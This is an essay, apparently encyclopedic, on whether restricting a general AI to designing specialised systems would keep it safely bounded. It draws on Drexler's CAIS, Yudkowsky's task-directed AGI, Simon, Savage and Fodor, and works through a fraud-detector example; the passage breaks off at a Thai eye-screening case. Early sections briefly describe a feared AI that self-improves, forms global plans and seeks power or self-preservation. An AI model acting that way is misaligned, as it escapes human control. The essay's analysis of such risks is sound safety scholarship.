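# Is designing specialised AI systems itself a domain-general problem?

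## The proposal to restrict a general AI to building specialised ones

A general AI can work competently across many unrelated subjects, including ones nobody prepared it for. A specialised system, or sub-AI, does one kind of task, such as screening scans or detecting card fraud. CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, contrasts a machine translation system with a versatile home assistant and raises the question of whether the more general system also brings higher risks. Some people who think it does propose using a general AI only as an AI designer, a system whose assigned work is to design, train and test specialised systems.

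Suppose a hospital wants help reading chest scans. An unrestricted general AI might read the scans itself, with access to patients' records and a say in their treatment. A general AI restricted to designing specialised systems would instead produce a scan reader. People would inspect and test it, and the hospital would then use only the scan reader.

The proposal is motivated by a worry about what an AI with broad abilities could do. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) describes the feared scenario, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself without guidance until it is superintelligent, meaning far more able than people. It gains broad knowledge of the world, forms long-range goals, makes plans of global scope and finds effective means to carry them out. A scan reader has almost none of these features, since its input is an image and its output is a score. The forum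 post *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for general AI) makes the same case with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It argues that AlphaFold needs no model of the world that includes itself, and so will never seek power or try to preserve itself. A narrow tool is also easier to reason about, and another post, *Bounded AI might be viable*, calls for systems whose possible effects people can reliably work out in advance.

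People built AlphaFold, but an economy that ran on such tools would need many of them. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark agree that small specialised models could be valuable for efficiency and safety, but they treat making strong narrow systems as an unsolved research problem. One difficulty they study is when developers can train such a model from scratch at all. The scale and difficulty of the work make it appealing to hand it to a machine. *Constructability*, a forum post with a related plan, describes its idea as automating the creation of expert narrow systems, something people have done for decades.

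### How developers make a specialised system

The work runs through roughly eight steps. A bank that wants to catch card fraud would go through them like this:

1. The bank chooses the task. It decides that the system will give every card payment a score for the likelihood of fraud, and what will happen to a payment with a high score.
2. Developers gather and label data. They collect past payments and mark each one as honest or fraudulent, relying on customers' complaints and investigators' findings.
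3. They choose an architecture and a training objective. The architecture is the mathematical form of the model, for instance a neural network with a certain arrangement of layers. The objective is the quantity that training will push down, such as a count of errors in which a missed fraud weighs more than a false alarm.
4. They train the model. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers, a little at a time, until its scores come close to the labels.
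5. They test it on labelled payments that they kept out of the training.
6. The bank deploys it by connecting it to live payments.
7. Staff monitor it. They look for missed fraud, for honest customers with blocked cards, and for changes in how people pay.
8. Developers revise it with new data and go back through the earlier steps.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes much the same sequence in engineering terms, from defining a function to upgrading a product in use. He notes that the stages overlap and loop.

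Choosing an architecture, training and running a test look like technical steps that a machine with no connection to the outside could carry out, given code, data and computing power. The other steps depend on the deployment environment, which is everything outside a specialised system that affects whether it works: users, adversaries, equipment, institutions and the data it will receive. The bank has to consider its customers and legal duties when it chooses the task. The accuracy of the labels depends on the investigation behind them, and monitoring involves watching how thieves change their methods. Even the technical steps need information from outside, because the relative weight of a missed fraud and a blocked card depends on the bank and its customers and can't be determined by computing alone.

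Automation of AI development began mostly with technical tasks. The early examples Drexler lists are programs that search for better network architectures, training algorithms and training settings, though people still had to define the space each program searched. He also separates basic AI research, which produces algorithms, components and training methods, from the development of applications. He thinks basic research can run fast and with little human involvement because its products need not affect the world directly. Applications usually do affect people directly, and many need repeated rounds of development with extensive human involvement. The scan reader and the fraud detector are applications, so an AI that designed them would be doing the kind of work where Drexler expects people to be needed most.

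### From Good's remark to task-directed AI

The idea that AI should design AI goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Good observed that designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* reproduces the conclusion that made the paper famous, that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

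Good inferred that a machine that could do everything could also design machines. His remark does not settle whether a machine that can design machines must also be able to do everything else. The proposal for an AI designer works only if it need not, or at least if its other abilities can be restrained.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, worked on the second possibility. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, describes a general AI that follows a series of orders from people, each limited enough to complete with bounded effort and resources. If someone orders it to paint one car pink, it paints one car pink and stops. A "Sovereign", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, instead acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. The entry gives several reasons why a task-directed AI might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users questions before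 and during the work, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. Its builders also have to convey only what counts as performing one task safely, which may be simpler than conveying the whole of human values. The entry estimates that the gain is modest, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The approach also carries a moral hazard, because the people who give the orders hold a great deal of power for as long as they use the machine.

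An AI designer fits this description because it is a task-directed AI whose every task is to build a specialised system. But in *Limited AGI* (last edited in 2017), Yudkowsky points to an obstacle. A general AI has no separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its builders cannot simply give it different levels of ability in each. Particular skills often come from a more general architecture. If skill at designing AI systems does too, the builders cannot keep that skill while removing the others.

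In the discussion beneath the Arbital entry, a critic doubted that an AI could carry out instructions at all without being able to predict its users fairly well, because it would have to know what they would regard as harm. A defender of the entry's idea replied that a cautious AI could make a burrito without predicting what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. This is plausible for burritos, but harder to defend for a fraud detector, which has to deal with people's behaviour.

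### Drexler's specialised problem solvers

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came at the problem from the side of the tools. His 2015 report assumes a difficult situation: AI systems can already build systems more intelligent than themselves, nobody can read their inner workings, commercial pressure ensures that people will use them, and no full solution to the control problem is ready. Drexler proposes to turn the machine's skill at improving AI systems to a different end, making them smaller. He writes the operation as a function:

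Improve(initial AI, initial AI, metric(tasks, minimum description length)) → distilled AI

The first entry is the system that does the work, and the second is the system it rewrites, here a copy of itself. The third is the measure of success. The product must still be able to learn a broad range of tasks from suitable lessons, and the best such product is the one with the shortest description. Shortening the description means removing whatever learning does not require. The product would leave out vocabulary, for example, because words take up a lot of room and it can learn them later. It would also leave out detailed plans for acting in the outside world, which take up room because they have to contain many particular facts about that world.

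This leaves a powerful learner that knows very little. Developers then teach separate copies different specialities, and they control and audit what each copy receives. They can shrink a trained specialist again so that it keeps only what its task needs, and they can start every job from the same saved state so that nothing carries over between jobs. Drexler's examples are theorem provers, computer architects and a designer of hypersonic aircraft, and he suggests that such specialists need no knowledge of language or politics. Since narrow specialists solve only parts of problems, he would link them into larger systems, in which one specialist talks to the users and turns what they want into a formal description of the engineering task.

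His examples all concern mathematics or physical engineering, where the knowledge a task requires is relatively easy to isolate. He concedes that in some fields the tasks contain information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. He also says that the techniques cannot ensure safety on their own, because specialised systems that are safe individually could together form a system with effectively unconstrained abilities.

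### Comprehensive AI Services

Four years later Drexler widened the scheme into a general picture of advanced AI called Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translation is the standard example. Rohin Shah's forum summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives a tighter definition, in which a service delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources and in bounded time.

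Any fixed collection of services leaves some tasks undone, so Drexler's model includes a service that develops new services. When no existing system can meet a request, this service trains a new system or combines old ones, so the collection can extend itself to any task. Drexler concludes that general intelligence amounts to a general capacity to develop new capabilities, and that this capacity can be separate from the systems that do the everyday work. A translation program, for example, does not need to be able to develop AI systems. Each finished product can be fixed software that its developers can test at length before release.

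Drexler's model differs from the plain proposal for an AI designer because it uses a pool of loosely linked services instead of a single general AI. Some services interpret a client's request and ask for clarification, while others suggest designs, build and test systems, attack them in search of faults, or monitor them in use. Drexler holds that none of these tasks requires universal competence, and adds that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. In his account, independent services can check one another's work, and people gradually move from writing code to describing tasks and judging results. Yet his list of the work involved also includes modelling human concerns and assessing feedback from users, so the pool has to contain a good deal of knowledge about people, whichever services hold it.

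Shah doubted that the arrangement would last. Systems that learn a whole job at once have tended to beat systems that engineers assemble from parts, and he expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build one. In the comments, Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, asked how anyone would build a service to judge how disruptive a new technology will be. History offers few examples to train on, and a narrow system could easily miss what is new about the case. A general-purpose reasoner might manage it, but then the world would no longer be following the services model. Shah answered that he could not really say how to implement such services. Drexler acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, and that the services could help people build the agents.

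### Practice in late 2026

General language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, already do much of the engineering at AI laboratories, by the laboratories' own measurements. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with participants from leading AI companies. At that time the models already helped most with engineering, especially coding, while choosing hypotheses and designing experiments were part of the scientists' work. One company employee described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone. These models are not restricted to building specialised systems, as the proposal would require. Their makers also offer them for every other kind of work, and much of what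 they help to build is the next general model.

The question is whether an AI can design a competent specialised system for any task people bring to it and still be limited in the way safety requires, or whether that work needs the broad understanding of the world that made a general AI worrying.

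## What makes a problem domain-general, and what makes a task bounded

Drexler holds that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. A critic might answer that the designer of a fraud detector has to know about thieves, banks and customers. Both could be right, because Drexler may mean that the job has a definite aim and end, while the critic means that nobody can say in advance what knowledge it will take.

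The word "general" is also ambiguous. A domain is a field of knowledge or activity, such as chess, chemistry or banking, and a problem is domain-general if it spans more than one. But a method can apply in every field without drawing on knowledge of any. Long division works on sums of money and on distances, and the program that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training works the same way on chest scans and card payments. Deciding whether to move a family abroad, by contrast, requires knowledge of jobs, schools, law and illness. Only this need for wide knowledge is a problem for the plan to keep an AI designer narrow.

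### Encapsulated and central processes

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) asked which parts of the human mind are modules, or special-purpose mechanisms. He asked five questions about any mental system: whether it deals with one domain or several, whether it is inborn, whether it is built from simpler processes, whether it has its own dedicated brain circuits, and whether it shares memory and attention with other systems. Each can be answered "more or less", so modularity comes in degrees. He then added a property he considered perhaps the most important, informational encapsulation. An encapsulated process draws only on its own store of information, whatever else the person knows.

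The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* quotes Fodor's example of a parser, the mechanism that identifies what kind of sentence a speaker has uttered. It uses only the sounds that reach the ear and the grammar of the language. Optical illusions show a similar restriction in vision, since two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

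Fodor contrasts such processes with central ones, like thinking and deciding what to believe, to which any fact may be relevant. The cause of a patient's headaches, for example, may lie in her blood, her marriage or a faulty boiler, and a doctor who listed the relevant subjects beforehand might well leave out boilers. Fodor suspected that modular systems might be the only ones cognitive science had a serious hope of understanding, and people who favour narrow AI for safety similarly hope that narrow systems can be understood.

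A scan reader is encapsulated because it is built to use only the image and its trained parameters. This does not mean that designing one is also an encapsulated task.

### Small worlds

Decision theory similarly distinguishes problems whose relevant possibilities someone can list from problems where nobody can. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954) sets out a theory of how a consistent person chooses under uncertainty. In this theory, the "world" is whatever the person is concerned about, a "state" is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an act assigns a consequence to each state.

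In Savage's example, a man takes over making an omelet. Five good eggs are in the bowl and a sixth lies unbroken beside it. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The sixth egg is either good or rotten, so the two states and three acts give six consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five good eggs wasted. If the man also does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the rest, Savage includes that uncertainty in the states, which makes four.

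Savage connects this method with the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to the limit, it would require a person to choose one plan for the rest of their life that accounts for every possible state of the universe, which he calls "utterly ridiculous". He thinks people can't fully apply it even to a picnic or a game of chess. They can, however, confine their attention to a small world, where looking ahead is feasible. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the opposite proverb, "Cross that bridge when you come to it", to define a large world as one where people cannot plan for some situations until they reach them.

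Savage could give no general rule for choosing a small world and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience. In his example of how the choice can go wrong, Jones is deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible or to keep the money. The simplest analysis treats the three options as fixed, known prizes, but in the larger world they are gambles. The worth of the convertible, for instance, depends on whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, whether his family falls ill and whether prices rise.

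This can distort probabilities as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that Jones thinks a dry summer and a wet one equally likely. A convertible is worth 3 units more to him than no car in a dry summer, and 1 unit more in a wet one, which is 2 units on average. An analyst treats the convertible as a fixed prize and works out Jones's beliefs from the bets he prefers. By Savage's formula, the analyst will arrive at

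Q(dry) = P(dry) × (gain if dry) ÷ (average gain) = 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.75

where P is Jones's real probability and Q is the one that the small world yields. Jones seems to think a dry summer three times as likely as a wet one. The analyst's model can be perfectly consistent, so nothing inside it gives the error away. Q equals P only if the prize adds the same amount in every state of the small world, and Savage saw no way to check this without taking the larger world "much too seriously". He felt that the danger of being misled in practice was remote. In an ordinary lottery, for instance, the winning number has no bearing on the rest of a person's life. But to know that a lottery is safe in this respect, one has to know something about life outside the lottery.

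### Ill-structured problems

Someone has to cut the small world out of the large one. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, regarded this as a large part of solving a problem. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six features of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
2. At least one "problem space", an organised set of possible situations, contains the starting point, the goal and every state that the solver may reach or consider on the way.
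3. The space also represents the possible moves from one state to another.
4. It can represent any knowledge that the solver may acquire about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the space reflects the laws of that world with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

A problem is ill structured to the extent that it lacks these features. Simon thought the boundary between well structured and ill structured problems was vague, partly because it depends on how powerful the problem solver is.

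Simon's main example is designing a house. At the start there is no definite test of success. Nobody could list all the structures and materials an architect might consider, among which Simon includes ice and camel hides. Drawings and models predict the real building only roughly. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and New York's air changed the colour of the Seagram Building.

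The architect copes by dividing the job into well-structured parts. A house becomes a floor plan and a structure, the structure becomes supports, roofing and utilities, and the utilities include a heating system. When the architect reaches the heating, they get the requirements from memory or a handbook, for example that the rooms must stay at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside. The problem is then well structured for a while. Simon describes the whole as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. The parts also interfere with one another, so a later decision can undo an earlier one, and the architect won't test a requirement that doesn't come to mind. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. Each of some fourteen departments had a fairly well-structured piece of work, but the overall process met none of the six criteria.

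Simon saw no reason why machines should need new kinds of mechanism to solve ill-structured problems. He thought an ordinary problem solver could handle them if it had a large memory that supplied relevant information as the work went on. This is encouraging for automating design, but it also suggests that the designer's knowledge would be hard to limit, because the memory has to hold whatever may become relevant. Breaking the design of a house into parts makes each step narrow, but it doesn't reduce the total knowledge that the architect must have or get from reference books and advisers.

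He came close to saying that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a problem solver. But he rejected the claim that formalising is all the real work. If it were, only the first in a series of similar problems would be difficult. That leaves room for people to structure the problems and a machine to solve them.

### Skill and the ability to acquire skills

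When people design a specialised system, they deserve some of the credit for what it achieves. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes this point about chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well has used a general ability to learn, whereas a chess program may play well because its developers were intelligent. Developers can also produce skill with built-in knowledge or very large amounts of training data. Chollet therefore distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire skills, and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new ones.

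*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) defines the measure roughly as the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed to do so. On this definition, generality is a scale with no threshold for counting as general. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence.

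Chollet argues that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range. This distinction matters here even if his definition of intelligence is too narrow. An AI designer's work looks very much like the exception, because it has to produce a new skill on request in one field after another. The fit is imperfect, since the skill ends up in a different system, and a designer with a large stock of ready-made methods might owe its success to the people who supplied them. Requests that those people did not foresee would better test the designer's own ability.

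### A definition of domain-generality

For the question about AI designers, we can use what the four accounts have in common and call a class of problems domain-general if nobody can name in advance a subject that contains all the facts needed to solve them. The definition applies to classes because solving any single problem takes a finite number of facts, which someone could list afterwards. It also allows degrees, since some classes only occasionally need facts from outside their usual subject.

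By this definition chess is not domain-general, even though it has far too many positions to list. Savage thought it too large for complete planning, and Simon counted a whole game as ill structured because the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. But its subject matter is fixed, because the rules and the position on the board alone determine which moves win. Medical diagnosis may involve far fewer possibilities, but nobody can say beforehand where they will come from.

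### Three ways for a task to be bounded

A system can be bounded in three separate ways. Its subject matter is bounded if what it knows and reasons about stays within a field that people can name in advance. Its objective is bounded if a definite result would complete its job. Its effects are bounded if its work can change only a limited part of the world, intentionally or not.

| Example | Subject matter | Objective | Effects |
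|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine that shows its moves on a screen | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded |
| Program that translates any text for any reader | Unbounded | Bounded | Unbounded |
| Trading program told to earn as much as it can from share prices | Bounded | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| General AI on a sealed computer, told to learn all it can, whose operators erase its work unread | Unbounded | Unbounded | Bounded |

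A translation program is done once it has translated a text, but the text may be about anything. To translate "she left the bank" into French, the program must tell from context whether "bank" means a lender or a riverside. Drexler uses translation to argue that broad knowledge can be safe. The effects of a translation depend on who reads it, since a wrong word may do much more harm in a peace treaty than on a menu.

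The trading program has information only about prices and orders. However, its job is never complete, no matter how much profit it makes, and its orders can move a market on which millions of people depend. The sealed AI is bounded only in its effects, and keeping them bounded means its operators get no use out of it. If they read its work, the limit on its effects would depend on what they did with it.

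An instruction to an AI designer can easily have a bounded objective. For example, "Build a detector that catches 95 per cent of the fraud in these records" has a definite end. But it does not specify how much the designer must know or limit what the detector will do to the bank's customers.

### Theorems, proteins and chip layouts

Proving a theorem in formal logic looks like the purest case of a bounded task, because a mechanical checker can judge the proof without information about the outside world. Simon found that it fails his fourth condition, since a good prover may use an analogy or a model from outside the original problem space, but any valid proof still follows from the axioms and rules supplied. Similarly, Savage notes that a person may not know the decimal digits of pi but could work them out by logic alone. Finding out how card thieves behave, by contrast, requires outside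 information.

Protein structure prediction depends on facts about the physical world, but those facts come from an identifiable field. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Laboratories have measured many protein shapes, so a developer can train a program on some and test it on others. The subject matter and the objective are both bounded. The effects are harder to limit, because people can use a predicted shape to look for a medicine or a poison. Developing a medicine also requires knowing whether the drug reaches the right tissue and whether patients will tolerate it, which cannot be determined from the protein's shape alone.

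Laying out a chip means placing the parts of a circuit on a surface and connecting them. The manufacturer supplies spacing rules, the circuit's designers supply the connections, and programs can check the layout against the rules and estimate its speed and power use. With these, the subject matter and the objective are bounded. The estimates fall short of Simon's fifth condition, since a finished chip can behave differently from its simulation. A layout alone changes nothing, but its effects could be very wide if a factory makes ten million copies. The subject matter also widens if the task is to decide what chip a company should make next, because the answer depends on customers, competitors and the programs people will want to run.

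### Closed and open design tasks

These cases suggest a working definition. A design task is closed if the designer can produce and judge a solution using only the supplied materials and what it can work out from them, however difficult the reasoning. In an open design task, the designer must observe the world or ask people to find out what matters and what counts as success.

One way to tell closed tasks from open ones is to imagine cutting the designer off from the world as soon as the task arrives. The task is closed if the designer could still produce a good solution and a scorer, the program or procedure that marks designs, could still judge it. Many real tasks fall in between, for instance when the data are complete but the standard of success is not. A task can also be open even though its objective is bounded. Halving a bank's fraud losses by December is a definite target with a deadline,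 but the bank's old records may not show how thieves will behave in the autumn.

A closed task can also be a poor copy of the open problem it represents. Chollet gives the example of Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning contests, where the winning models are often too specialised to the contest to be used on the real problem. He regards task performance as the right measure of success only if the system is needed solely to handle the task as first specified.

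Fraud detection can be a closed or an open design task. It is closed if a bank supplies a file of labelled payments, a cost for each kind of error and a fixed amount of computing time, and asks for the model with the lowest total cost. It is open if the bank asks for a system that reduces its losses from fraud without driving honest customers away. To turn the open task into the closed one, somebody must choose the payments, check the labels and set the costs. If the AI designer makes those choices itself, it is working on the open task.

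## The argument that designing AI systems has no boundary of subject matter

The objection to the proposal is that nobody can say in advance how much of the world an open design task will involve, so restricting a general AI to design work may restrict it very little. There seems to be no standard statement of this objection, so the version below reconstructs it from points that several writers have made separately. Here, to "model" something means to represent it well enough to predict how it will respond.

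1. Whether a specialised system is competent depends on its deployment environment.
2. To design a competent system, the designer must model that environment.
3. The environments for which people want specialised systems have no common limit of subject matter.

*First conclusion:* a designer that can produce a competent system for any task people bring has no bound on its subject matter.

4. A designer with such models is not bounded in the way that safety needs.

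*Second conclusion:* restricting a general AI to designing specialised systems does not bound it in the way that safety needs.

### Why the conclusions follow

Let K(t) be the facts about the deployment environment that a competent system for task t depends on. By premises 1 and 2, a designer that can handle every task must model K(t) for every t. If the designer's subject matter were bounded, some field that people could name in advance would contain K(t) for every t. Premise 3 rules out such a field, so the first conclusion follows.

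Whether the second conclusion follows depends on what "bounded" means in premise 4. If it means bounded in subject matter, as in the first conclusion, the argument is valid, but premise 4 then amounts to the claim that safety requires a limit on what the designer knows, which many people would dispute. If it means bounded in objective or effects, the conclusion that the designer is unsafe doesn't follow, because the first three premises are only about subject matter. A translation program, for example, can handle text on any subject and still have a bounded objective.

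### Writers who have argued parts of it

*Comments on CAIS* (2019) comes closest to stating the argument. It is by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed Comprehensive AI Services with Drexler several times. Ngo argues that even if developers have many bounded, effective modules, combining them to perform well on new tasks will still be difficult and "will require a broad understanding of the world". The system that combines them would also need superhuman planning ability, and it would probably have to work over arbitrarily long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans.

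Combining existing modules is one way of designing a specialised system, so Ngo's point supports premises 2 and 3. It supports premise 4 less strongly, because the danger he describes comes from broad knowledge together with a certain kind of objective. He thinks the combining system may be dangerous if it is goal-oriented, because it can then use the modules for its own goals.

Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the combining system out of bounded services too. If so, he says, their real disagreement is about whether such a divided system could compete with a unified one. Ngo doubts it could. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations, essays and background knowledge, and he could not see how that work could be divided among separate services. One person's experience of writing an essay is weak evidence, but the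 general language models that now do much of the engineering at AI laboratories also fit his expectation better than Drexler's. Their success does not show that a divided system would have failed.

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, argues something similar about research and development jobs in general, that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs. Epoch AI took fourteen tasks of medical scientists from an American survey of occupations and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone, meaning language, logic, mathematics or coding. Those six included only one of the five most important tasks. The language model GPT-4.5 labelled the tasks of twelve research occupations, with similar results.

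These labels are rough guesses, and they concern breadth of ability more than breadth of subject matter. Much of what the scientists need beyond reasoning is skill with samples and equipment, which a software designer can do without. Someone could also be good at all fourteen tasks yet know nothing about card fraud. The exercise suggests that research jobs are broader than they look but does not establish premise 3.

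An older remark by the roboticist Rodney Brooks bears on premise 2. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical paper on Brooks, quotes his complaint that researchers did the abstraction themselves, "leaving little for the AI programs to do but search". Abstraction here means deciding which features of the world matter and leaving out the rest. If Brooks was right, the researchers did the part of the work that required an understanding of the world before the program started. A machine that replaced them would have to do that part as well.

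Drexler rejects the second conclusion but accepts much of the reasoning behind the first. He expects great demand for AI design systems that can model the external world, make plans and communicate with people, and he notes that dangerous AI is usually described this way. He mainly disputes premise 4.

### A card-fraud detector

The bank's fraud detector shows what premises 1 and 2 involve in practice. All the figures here are invented. Suppose that the bank handles a million card payments a day and that 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000, are fraudulent. An AI designer delivers a detector that catches 90 per cent of the fraud and blocks 1 per cent of honest payments. Each day, then:

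- Frauds stopped = 0.9 × 1,000 = 900
- Honest payments refused = 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- Share of alarms that are correct = 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8 per cent

About eleven in twelve alarms are false, because honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1 and even a low error rate on honest payments produces many of them. Counting errors would be a poor way to judge the detector, because it classifies about 99.0 per cent of payments correctly, whereas a program that never blocked anything would classify about 99.9 per cent correctly.

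The designer can change these results by moving the threshold, the score above which the detector blocks a payment. Suppose that with a higher threshold the detector catches 70 per cent of the fraud and blocks only 0.1 per cent of honest payments, and that staff spend five minutes on each alarm.

| Each day | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds stopped | 900 | 700 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 300 |
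| Honest payments refused | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 8% | 41% |
| Staff time | 908 hours | 142 hours |

The low threshold stops 200 more frauds and refuses 8,991 more honest payments. Leaving staff time aside, it is better only if a missed fraud costs the bank more than about 45 times as much as refusing an honest payment (8,991 ÷ 200). If the average fraud costs £90, the two designs break even when a refusal costs £2. The designer can estimate the average cost of a fraud from the payment records, which contain each payment's amount and a fraud label, but the records don't include the cost of a refusal.

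That cost depends partly on customers' patience. Someone who makes 300 honest payments a year would have about three refused under the low threshold. One customer might confirm the payment on her phone and forget about it, while another, stranded at a hotel desk, might move to a rival bank and take years of business with him. How many leave depends on how easy it is to change banks and how rivals treat their customers.

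The choice of threshold also depends on how many staff the bank has. The low threshold creates work for more than 110 people on eight-hour shifts. If the bank has only 20, alarms will pile up and customers will wait longer to get their cards working again, which makes each refusal more costly. The high threshold needs about 18 people, so a bank with 20 might prefer it even if its customers were very patient.

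The law can change the answer again. If the bank must refund the victims of fraud, each missed fraud costs it more. If it must give reasons for a refusal, it may be unable to use a model whose scores nobody can explain. Even with an overall refusal rate of 1 per cent, the bank may refuse one ethnic group much more often, which could be illegal.

Finally, thieves adapt. If they learn that the new detector blocks large purchases, they may switch to small ones. Suppose the share of fraud it catches then falls from 90 to 45 per cent. It would stop 450 frauds a day and still refuse 9,990 honest payments, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The designer could not have learned this from the bank's records, because the bank collected them while thieves were facing the old detector.

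Drexler observes that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks. He says that no amount of knowledge of physics would let anyone infer a Wikipedia article without knowledge of language. He offers this as a means of control, since developers can limit what a system can do by limiting the information they give it. In the fraud detector case, this limit also counts against the proposal, because a designer that sees only the payment records is well contained but cannot tell which of the two thresholds the bank should use.

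The bank's managers could fill the gap by telling the designer that a refusal costs £2, that 20 people are available and that certain laws apply. The designer would then need no understanding of impatience or employment. The managers could also add records of closed accounts to the data, but they would have to realise that closed accounts matter and guess what the thieves will do next. The example therefore shows that somebody must understand the bank's surroundings, but Premise 2 requires the AI designer to understand them.

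### Three strengths of conclusion

People who say that AI design needs general understanding may mean any of three things.

The weak conclusion is that some design tasks need knowledge of many subjects, whoever supplies it. The open version of the fraud task supports this because it requires knowledge of crime, law, staffing and customers' behaviour. A defender of the proposal can accept the weak conclusion without much trouble, by having people supply the knowledge or by turning such tasks down.

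The argument's first conclusion, which requires premises 1, 2 and 3 together, is that a designer for arbitrary tasks must itself have general understanding. This could be true even if each task needed only one narrow subject, because different tasks would need different subjects. After the fraud detector, someone may ask for a scan reader, and the designer will have to know how hospitals' scanners differ and what radiologists do with a doubtful score. The next request may be for a system that spots disease in cassava leaves photographed on farmers' phones. A designer that accepts all these requests needs all this knowledge, and nobody can predict what the next request will involve.

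The strong conclusion, that any competent AI design needs general understanding, is false if a closed design task counts as AI design. In the closed version of the fraud task, a designer can look for the cheapest model without knowing what a bank is. A defender could answer that the real designers were the people who prepared the task. The defender may be right about who deserves the credit, but would still be conceding that an AI can do the remaining work with narrow knowledge.

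The middle conclusion is the most serious problem for the proposal. It applies to an AI designer that could supply whatever specialised systems an economy needs, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and that ability is largely why an AI designer is attractive.

### Which premise each reply attacks

Chess engines and AlphaFold cast doubt on premise 1. A chess engine, for example, can find winning moves whoever its users are. Such cases refute the strong conclusion, but the middle conclusion still holds if enough of the systems people want are like the fraud detector.

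Most practical replies are objections to premise 2. Their defenders accept that a detector has to suit its bank, but they expect people to do the modelling and hand over the results, either as a written specification or as a test suite that a scorer can run. Drexler adds that the task may not need a formal description. Developers of translation systems have never formally defined translation, since the training data, objective and resource limits convey the task implicitly. This works less well for the bank, because it has not yet chosen its objective.

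Drexler also suggests that AI development systems could consult people when necessary and use models that predict what people would approve of. He would train these models on news, history, fiction, law and philosophy, among other things, so this reply only moves the broad knowledge to another component.

Developers can avoid premise 3 by limiting what they build. If they accept only requests for chip layouts, the environments may well have a common limit. Assigning a different designer to each subject has a similar effect, and Drexler expects the methods for designing circuits, aircraft structures and chemical syntheses to remain distinct. But he can't simply drop premise 3, because he wants the services together to cover every task. Dividing a single job among several services is instead a reply to premise 2. If one service talks to the bank, another writes the technical specification and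 a third tests designs, perhaps none of them has to model the whole environment. Ngo's point about combining modules still applies, because something has to make the parts work together for this particular bank.

Drexler makes the remaining reply, which accepts the first conclusion and denies premise 4. He argues that when computing has a price, optimising a system for a bounded task removes abilities that the task does not use, just as a racing car has no room for a busload of passengers. He leaves open how many tasks are as safe as translation, and he warns that similar knowledge in a corporation that maximised profit without constraint could bring enormous risks. His argument is also less reassuring for an AI designer that takes any request, because almost any knowledge might be useful for its next job and optimisation would have much less to remove.

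## How far a specialised system's competence depends on its surroundings

According to premise 1, whether a specialised system is competent depends on its deployment environment. The fraud detector example made this seem plausible, but its figures were invented. Some of the best evidence about real systems comes from medicine, where researchers have studied software in both the laboratory and clinics, and compared its results between hospitals.

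### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. Thailand aimed to screen 60 per cent of its diabetic patients each year, but it had only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million of them. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and an answer could take ten weeks. Google's neural network detected the disease with more than 90 per cent accuracy in the laboratory and could in principle answer within ten minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

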